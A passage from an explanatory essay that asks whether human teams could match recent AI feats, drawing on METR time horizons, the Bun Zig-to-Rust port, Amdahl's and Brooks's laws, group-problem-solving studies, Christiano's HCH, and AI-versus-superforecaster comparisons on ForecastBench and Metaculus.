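Success rates on real work inside a company look much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In February, Opus 4.6 already had a 50% chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. Naam's *The Most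 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real work that AI systems can do.

He is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks should not be treated as a forecast for a real workplace. But OpenAI's hours are also estimates, and its employees already know their own projects. A task that takes an insider three hours might take an equally skilled outsider two days. Part of the gap may come from this prior knowledge, which was the commenter's objection to Ngo.

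METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results from November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of the added tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models' performance as borderline above the bar. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

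Even with better tests, a long time horizon cannot show that a model has done something people couldn't. METR measures a task's length by the time a person takes, or would take, to finish it, so it only assigns lengths to tasks it believes a person can do. A sceptic could accept even a month-long horizon and still believe that people could have done each part.

### Matching a result and reaching the best possible one

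When a task has a clear end, after which there is nothing left to improve, the hours a person needs to finish it describe the human effort fairly well. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. A single expert could therefore feasibly match a successful run in two and a half working days. The 20 hours is an estimate for one exercise, though, and three successes in ten do not establish a 50% time horizon of 20 hours.

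Other tasks are open-ended. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to speed it up. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In April 2026, a model made it about 52 times as fast.

Anthropic's figures don't establish how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold speed-up, because they don't show how the time grows with the speed-up. If the two grow in proportion, a person would need 13 times as long as for a fourfold speed-up, or 52 to 104 hours. If each further fourfold gain takes another four to eight hours, the total is only 11 to 23 hours, because two fourfold gains already give a factor of 16. Both estimates could be far too low, since programmers usually find the easy savings first.

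People may also be unable to match the model in any number of hours. If the best they can achieve on this program is a factor of 40, they could not reach the model's 52 even with a year instead of a week. If they can reach 60, they could match the model given enough time, and its advantage is speed. The four to eight hours needed for a factor of 4 don't show which case is true. No one has measured how long skilled people take to reach 52, how far the best of them get before they stop improving, or how much working as a team would change either answer.

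RE-Bench, a benchmark METR published in 2024, shows how to estimate the hours people would need to match an AI system. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. METR compared their scores under equal time budgets, then repeated the comparison with larger budgets. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

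Those scores describe the agents of 2024 and are no guide to current ones. The design is still useful because it shows how much people gain from more time. A critic who had seen only the two-hour result would have concluded that people could not keep up, and one who had seen only the 32-hour result would have found the agents unimpressive. The equivalent for Anthropic's training program would be to record the experts' best speed-up after eight hours, a week and a month.

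Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. One was a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People improve the record in such competitions over time, so it is a better guide to how far people can get than one person's working day.

### A worked estimate: the Bun port

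Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026, Sumner used an AI model to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust.

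*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an AI model to port Bun from Zig to Rust. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. Copies of the model then translated 1,448 files, and two other copies checked each translation for faults. The copies next worked through about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, then fixed failing tests until Bun's entire existing test suite passed. About 64 copies were running at once at the peak. Sumner monitored them and changed their instructions when something went wrong, as when several copies began overwriting one another's work. The port took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at list prices.

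Sumner's own estimate can serve as the low figure. He thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year, or three person-years.

The high figure assumes that the port would overrun, as such projects usually do. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months takes about 18 if the team is lucky and can take more than two years. If Sumner's three engineers overran as much as a nine-month project that takes two years, they would need 2.7 years instead of one, and the port would take eight person-years.

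Three to eight person-years is about 5,300 to 14,100 person-hours, assuming 220 eight-hour working days a year. The size of the program provides a check on this range. To finish in three person-years, each engineer would have to complete 811 lines per working day, or one every 35 seconds, including testing and repairs. Eight person-years would require 304 lines a day. Translating existing code is quicker than writing new code, but three person-years still looks optimistic. At 100 finished lines a day, the port would take 24 person-years.

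Several things could move the estimate:

- Sumner is judging a project that never took place. He also works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a large figure, although his own estimate looks low when set against the line count.
- His engineers already know the code. New ones would have to learn it first, and there may not be three people with that knowledge and a free year.
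- The Pragmatic Engineer's overruns happen largely because the old program keeps gaining features while the team is rewriting it. Sumner assumes that Bun would have stood still for the year, in which case a factor of 2.7 is too high.
- The finishing line is uncertain. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and security reviews and tidying continued after the 11 days. A human team would have made mistakes too, but nobody knows how many.
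- The test suite existed beforehand. People could have used it as well, so it does not favour the model, but neither the 11 days nor the person-years include the work of writing it.

Even with these uncertainties, the estimate indicates that a small team could feasibly have ported Bun in one to three years, so the result does not show that the model can do something engineers cannot. But the port was unlikely to happen without the model. Sumner writes that "we never would've done that", because it would have meant a year without new features or fixes, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs one at a time.

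The port was quick because dozens of copies could work on it day and night. If all 64 copies had run without a break for 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours in total. They probably worked fewer, since 64 was the peak, but the total may well fall within the range for human engineers. A single copy may therefore have been no faster per hour than a person.

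## Checking whether the work can be divided among people

You can't tell from a total in person-hours whether a large group could finish a job sooner than a small one. Working in parallel, 64 copies of a model ported Bun in 11 days. If 64 engineers worked eight hours a day for 11 days, they would put in 5,632 person-hours, slightly more than the three person-years that Jarred Sumner thought the port would take. But few people who have managed programmers would expect the engineers to finish in that time. They would have to learn the code, agree on how to translate it and avoid undoing one another's changes, and some of them would have nothing to do until others had finished.

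### Work that has to happen in order

Computer designers met the same problem in the 1960s, when many hoped to gain speed by linking processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought that even if designers cut that share by half or slightly more, the machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

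His paper contains no equations, but other engineers later turned the argument into a formula, Amdahl's law. Let *s* be the share of a job that is serial, meaning that its steps must wait for earlier steps. Then *n* workers can speed up the job by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

The serial part takes as long as it did before, and the workers share the rest equally. As the number of workers *n* grows, the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the work that is serial.

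Suppose a job contains 10,000 hours of work and 5% of it is serial. Ten people would finish in 1,450 hours, a hundred in 595, and a thousand in about 510. No number of people could finish in less than 500 hours, which is more than twelve working weeks. If an AI system did this job in a week, nobody could match its time by recruiting more people, because even a team working in shifts has only 168 hours in a week. An AI system that takes each step ten times as fast as a person shortens the serial part, which extra workers can't do.

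Nobody publishes how much of the work in a typical feat has to be done in sequence, but it is often easy to find the points where everyone has to wait. In the Bun port, writing the guide, translating the code, fixing the compiler errors and fixing the failing tests largely had to happen in that order. Within each stage after the guide, though, the work divided well.

Amdahl's law is most discouraging when the size of the job is fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. His laboratory ran three physics simulations with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of 111 to 201 for those shares, but Gustafson reports 1,016 to 1,021. His team had enlarged the simulations along with the machine, and the serial part stayed about the same size, so it became a tiny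 share of the total.

Gustafson's reasoning and Amdahl's limit are both right, but they apply to different cases. If a feat is impressive for its quantity, as with the 271 Firefox bugs, Gustafson's reasoning supports the dedicated-analyst argument, because a hundred researchers can search far more files in a month than one can. If the feat is a single difficult result with a deadline, the job has a fixed size and Amdahl's limit applies.

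AI systems also face the limit wherever they have to wait for a person. In Liang's model (*The Novelty Bottleneck*, 2026), a person must settle every decision that an AI agent cannot predict from what it already knows, and this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. Liang's simulations only work out the consequences of his assumptions, and he accepts that those assumptions could fail for an agent able to learn during a task.

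### What it costs to add people

Amdahl's law leaves out the time workers spend communicating, which Brooks (1975) took into account in *The Mythical Man-Month*. He wrote that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can share a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton, and that this is nowhere near true of programming large systems.

New workers need training, and the amount of training rises in proportion to their number. The work of coordination can rise much faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If each pair on the 10,000-hour job has to talk for just one hour in total, each person loses *n* − 1 hours.

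| People | Hours to finish, without talking | Pairs | Hours to finish, with one hour per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 45 | 1,459 |
| 100 | 595 | 4,950 | 694 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 499,500 | 1,509 |

On these assumptions the best team has about a hundred people, and a team of a thousand is slower than a team of ten.

Brooks is best known for the rule that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was a gross simplification. In his example, three people have four months to finish a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people working on the job. When that month ends, the five have one month left and more than seven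 person-months of work to do, partly because they have had to divide the work again. They finish as late as they would have without the newcomers.

An imagined team of analysts can avoid this problem, since whoever imagines it can have everyone start on the first day. The team can also be organized so that fewer pairs of people need to talk. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. But then something one team has learned reaches another only if both leaders see that it matters. That would be a small problem for researchers hunting for bugs in separate files, but could be a large one for people designing a single mechanism.

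Studies of the effect in real projects have produced conflicting results. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, re-examined a dispute between two groups at ETH Zürich over open-source software, whose code is public and often has many contributors. Didier Sornette's group had found that a project's output typically grows faster than its number of contributors, while Ingo Scholtes's group had found that it grew more slowly in all 58 projects they examined. Both groups attributed the difference to the choice of projects, since most of Sornette's were small and all of Scholtes's were large.

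Gut and Goldman ran each group's method on the other's projects and found that the results depended more on the method than on the projects. Sornette's method showed output growing faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method showed the opposite in 130 of Sornette's 159. Each analysis had a flaw that favoured its own conclusion. Sornette's averages left out weak relationships between team size and output. Scholtes's data included the first days of each project, when one developer may upload months of earlier work and so appear unusually productive.

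A later study by Gote and colleagues, which Gut and Goldman also discuss, found slight gains from adding people to teams of fewer than 20 and losses above that. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), the study's overall conclusion was that the average member produces less as a team grows. We should therefore expect some loss per person in a team of hundreds, but these studies don't give a reliable figure for it.

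### Richardson's hall of human computers

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had worked out how to forecast weather by arithmetic, imagined the kind of organisation that the dedicated-analyst argument requires. Thousands of human computers would sit in a hall like a theatre, with a map of the world on its walls, and each would calculate the weather for the part of the map where they sat. Illuminated signs would display each number so that neighbouring computers could read it. From a pulpit in the middle, the man in charge would shine a rosy light on regions that were running ahead and a blue light on those that were behind. Lynch quotes Richardson's description in *An Artist's Impression of Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory*.

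The calculation is easy to divide by place, because the weather in one column of air over the next few hours depends only on that column and those near it. But it can't be divided by time, because nobody can calculate the weather at six o'clock until the people in the hall have finished calculating it for three o'clock.

Richardson estimated that 32 people, using three-hour time steps, could calculate two points on the map fast enough to keep pace with the weather. He multiplied this by 2,000 active columns to get a staff of 64,000. In a preface to a later edition, Sydney Chapman objected that Richardson had counted only a quarter of the squares in his grid, so the staff should be 256,000. *Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) revised the figure to 204,800, because each group of 32 handled a pair of squares, one for pressure and one for wind, and the whole globe needed 6,400 groups.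 Lynch suspects that the original 64,000 covered only the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

Even 204,800 people would only finish each forecast as the weather arrived. Lynch calculates that the hall would need more than a million people to run five times faster than the weather. His figure assumes that 160 people can do the work of 32 in a fifth of the time, which Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt.

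Richardson also tried the method himself, while driving ambulances in France during the First World War. He calculated that the pressure at one place would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, but the barometer there had hardly moved. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, traces the error to an imbalance between the pressures and winds that Richardson started from. Lynch repeated the forecast on a computer and got the same answer, but when he smoothed the starting data first, the predicted change was less than one hectopascal.

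A full hall would have made the same mistake faster and for the whole planet. Richardson's three-hour step was also too long. In the 1920s, after his book appeared, mathematicians showed that the calculation becomes unstable unless the step is short in relation to the spacing of the grid. Shorter steps mean more rounds of arithmetic, which have to be done one after another however many people are available. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, produced four 24-hour forecasts with much simpler equations than Richardson's, and each forecast took about 24 hours.

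Richardson's hall was possible in principle but never feasible as he described it. Besides a million clerks, forecasters lacked good measurements of the upper air and the theory that later made the calculation manageable.

### What a group adds to its best member

Unlike clerks, who follow a fixed method, groups of analysts have to find one, and psychologists have spent a century testing whether people do this better together. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), Ivan Steiner treated a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus what it loses through faulty process. Groups lose productivity when people get in each other's way or try less hard. Their potential depends on the task. When people shovel snow, their efforts add up, but on a puzzle with one right answer, the group's potential is usually that of its best member, because only one person needs to solve it.

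Many results that favour groups over individuals are less impressive than they sound, because a group can easily beat the average individual without gaining anything from working together. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. A fairer test compares the group with the best of an equal number of people working alone.

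Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues ran that test in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Ten letters stood for the ten digits in an unknown order. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. Solvers could learn a lot from a clever sum. For example, all ten letters add up to 45, so the answer shows which letters stand for 4 and 5.

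Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. The benefits of working together outweighed the losses Steiner described. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals, on puzzles in which letters stand for the digits of a sum.

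Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four were as good as the best of four individuals at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) summarises a 1932 experiment in which groups also corrected errors well. On problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. An extra colleague seems more reliable at spotting wrong ideas than at finding the right one.

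Some groups may be generally good at thinking, in the way that some people are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in one of the two studies a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its cleverest member. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions in faces and took more equal turns in conversation.

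Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested this with 312 people in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017) and found nearly the reverse. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking did not help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) doubted that Woolley's data supported a single factor. Woolley and others answered in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill. The dispute matters more for choosing the members of an imagined team than for deciding its size, because almost all of this evidence comes from small groups spending an hour or two on a puzzle, and none of it shows how 500 experts would perform over a year.

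### A protein and a chess game

Two public events involved much larger groups and had different results. The first used Foldit, an online game in which players fold a protein and are scored on its estimated energy. Natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes, so a better score suggests a more realistic fold. For more than a decade, researchers had failed to determine the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. They had X-ray data from crystals of the enzyme but needed a roughly correct model to interpret it. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that Foldit players, few of whom had any training in biochemistry, had produced a model in about three weeks that was good enough for the researchers to solve the structure.

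The other event was a chess game in 1999 between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who logged on to a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part as "the World". They voted on each move, with a day to decide and advice from four young players. One of them, Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis with volunteers on a message board. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

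A crowd of 50,000 mostly ordinary players gave the world champion his hardest game. They lost, as a sceptic about crowds can point out, but they would have had no chance against him one at a time.

The groups differed more in what they could do with a good idea than in talent. A Foldit player who improved a fold saw the score change immediately, and teammates could open the improved model and continue from it. Thousands of bad folds did no harm, because only the best one counted. In the chess game, volunteers could divide the analysis by taking different lines of play, but the World had to choose one move every day, and each move limited the ones after it. No score could settle arguments about a difficult position. A vote from someone who had glanced at the board counted as much as one from someone who had studied it all night. Late in the game, Krush's recommendation for one move did not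 appear on the website in time, and the voters chose another.

### Companies and superintelligence

By combining specialists, a company can design a rocket that no single engineer could. This makes it broader than any one person, but not necessarily deeper. Some people think that if a crowd can trouble a world champion, a well-run company with thousands of specialists might already be more than human, and they sometimes conclude that superintelligence is familiar and manageable.

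A larger group can find somewhat better ideas when its members propose them separately and keep the best. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten independent ideas will average about 131, the best of 100 about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. If all 8 billion people contributed an idea, the best would average about 228. Each further gain requires vastly more people, and real colleagues do worse because they share training and tend to think of the same things.

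Someone also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the strongest moves of the match. A member of a committee of Go experts might well have suggested that move, but the committee would probably have voted it down.

A commenter under the article by AI Impacts offers a stricter standard. An ordinary player who sees a modern chess program make an odd move should assume the move is good, because the player has no hope of finding a better one. The commenter argues that companies don't deserve the same trust. Share prices often rise when a company dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had seen a mistake that the company kept making for years. AI Impacts replied that this kind of superiority is relative, so a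 company can have it over one person but not over a market.

The reply is fair, but the comparison with companies still gives limited support to the dedicated-analyst argument. Companies show that people can match a system whose strength is volume or breadth. They are much weaker evidence that people can match a system whose strength is responding quickly, because a company cannot answer a question faster than the people who must agree to the answer.

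### Christiano's tree of people

The best theoretical case for the argument comes from AI safety research. In 2016 Paul Christiano described an arrangement he called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a hard question and a limited time to answer it. She can pass smaller questions to equally capable people, who can divide their questions further in the same way. Each person sees only their own question and the answers that come back to them. Christiano hoped that developers could train AI systems to imitate this tree of people, so that the systems would become very capable while still reasoning in steps that people endorse.

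If everyone asks ten questions and the chain is six questions deep, the tree contains 1,111,111 people. At 15 minutes each, they do about 278,000 hours of work. If people can ask all ten questions at once, and writing and reading take no extra time, the answer takes an hour and three-quarters. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, none of the work can be done in parallel, so by Amdahl's law the extra people save no time and the answer takes almost 32 years.

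Dividing a question in this way may lose something. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested a small part of this concern in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step and saw neither the review nor the other steps. Participants caught some bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

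Jeff Wu, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried a task that divides more naturally in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A language model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, until it had one for the whole book. Human trainers could judge each small step without reading the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. That result partly reflects a model that is weak by today's standards, so it is poor evidence about what people could do by dividing the work in the same way. The task does illustrate a risk of dividing work this way, because a detail in chapter two may look trivial to everyone who has not read chapter thirty.

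Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised the general form of this worry in *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018). He doubted that people who each think briefly and exchange messages could reach the insights that one exceptional person reaches by holding a whole problem in mind for a long time. A physicist who spends years on a theory learns which approaches are hopeless and which facts belong together, and a stranger with 15 minutes cannot learn this from her notes.

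Christiano answered that no single member of the tree has to hold the whole insight. The group can write down a large and complicated body of understanding, and different people can consult and revise different parts of it. The tree can also work differently from a physicist, using an enormous number of people to search slowly through possibilities she would have skipped. He regarded it as an open question whether this works for every kind of problem.

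In one sense Christiano must be right, because the people in a large enough tree could work like Turing's clerks and carry out whatever computation a physicist's brain performs, even if none of them understood it. Yudkowsky made the related point that if the intelligence lies in the rules and not in the people, their good sense no longer guarantees that the system will behave safely. The more interesting version of the proposal requires people to understand the pieces they handle, and the few experiments on that version have been small.

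Griffiths (2020) explains in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* why this is so much harder for people than for machines. Developers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another, but people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they teach, write and talk. When Sumner started another copy of the model, it knew as much about programming as the others did. A new engineer on a human team would have brought different knowledge and spent weeks learning the code.

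### A short test

Someone who wants to know whether a larger group could have matched a particular feat can ask three questions. Can people split the task into parts that can mostly be done at the same time? Can they check partial results before the whole task is finished? Can they pass on their findings in words, figures or files, so that the next person doesn't have to start again?

| Work | Can people split it? | Can they check partial results? | Can they pass results on? |
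|---|---|---|---|
| Searching Firefox for bugs | Yes, by file | Yes, by reproducing the fault | Yes, in a bug report |
| Porting Bun | Mostly, once a guide exists | Yes, with the compiler and the tests | Yes, as code |
| Folding a protein in Foldit | Yes, into separate attempts | Yes, by the score | Yes, as a saved model |
| Forecasting in Richardson's hall | By place but not by time | The arithmetic yes, the forecast no | Yes, as numbers |
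| Playing Kasparov | The analysis yes, the choice of move no | Only roughly | Partly |

If people can clearly split the task, check partial results and pass on their understanding, it is reasonable to divide the person-hours among a large team, allowing for training and coordination. If they can't split the task, the time one excellent person would need is a better guide than total person-hours. If they can't check partial results, a bigger group will have more good ideas but no reliable way to identify them. If they can't pass on their understanding, each new member has to develop it from scratch, so the estimate should include years of study for each person.

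## Testing AI against the best people and teams

An estimate of the people and hours needed to match an AI system is a guess until a contest tests it, and a contest is most informative when someone has predicted the result beforehand. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made such a prediction in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity. They predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

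Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outdo people at chess, which they attribute to speed, but they think few real-world tasks call for fast calculation or quick reactions. In many other tasks, they expect chance to limit how well anyone can do. Election results, for example, are partly random, and no forecaster can remove the resulting "irreducible error". They believe trained people are already close to this limit.

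Only a clear AI lead over the best teams would prove Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction wrong, so it would hold if AI systems drew level and then stopped improving. The blogger Scott Alexander generally disagrees with them, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) he called the prediction a great test case and expected a decisive answer within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the wording needs care, and they had not settled how far to excuse minor human failings, such as limited patience or the habit of giving a 90% chance to things that happen 75% of the time.

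### How to score a forecast

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance may have judged well even if it doesn't happen, so researchers score many forecasts and take the average. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

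If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is Narayanan and Kapoor's irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster cannot improve on that. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, a difference that is easily hidden by luck. The perfect forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 questions like this one.

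The score also depends on how hard the questions are. As Alexander points out, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Researchers therefore have to compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust the scores for difficulty.

### ForecastBench and a baseline from 2024

Much of the recent argument about AI forecasters concerns a July 2026 claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's forecasting benchmark, and superforecasters are the people with the best forecasting records. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could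 60 days ahead.

AI systems had been catching up for some time. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that the best models scored better than a human crowd but significantly worse than a group of experts. That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed a result on ForecastBench that was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that LLMs would match them in November 2026.

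By July, the institute could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because it can also result from testing them on too few questions. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

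Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

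Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. When superforecasters work for the company, they discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the human baseline is accurate. The superforecasters and the latest models have not answered any of the same questions.

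The superforecasters and Cassi's system answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. According to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus 2026), it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. The 39 superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 points, but on only 57 resolved market questions. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, running from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters and from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi.

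The published scores can also mislead when compared over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions (higher is better). By August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, but the institute's scale had shifted as it added harder questions.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a price from ten days before their answers are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the price,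 barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying the prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system matched them. Access to the prices did make the contest less demanding, because both sides started from other people's estimates. On half of the market questions, the price was also within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for disagreement.

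The choice of questions is another problem in testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Good Judgment notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company prefers a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system only kept pace with the market in that test, while Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. But the Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so that sample is also small.

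A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench puts AI at a disadvantage by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any particular member, so it is a stronger benchmark than one superforecaster, though probably a weaker one than a team whose members talk to each other. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

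### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) presents the results.

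Metaculus made a team from each side by combining individual forecasts. It picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that no bot was picked because it got lucky on the shared questions. It took the median of each team's probabilities for yes-or-no questions and averaged the members' distributions for numerical ones.

It then scored the bot team head-to-head against the Pro team. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

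| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

With a score of −20, the bots had typically given about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. With the spring score of −1.25, they had given about 1% less. The confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could easily have been luck. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

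In the spring ranking of individuals, however, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and only two bots finished above the tenth. Metaculus ranked everyone by total points, which counted against bots that skipped questions. One of them, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the Pros but answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

Pooling probably helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although Metaculus warns that these differences are very noisy. Adding weaker bots clearly made the teams worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction emphasised teams, so the near-tie between teams is better evidence about it than the Pros' lead as individuals.

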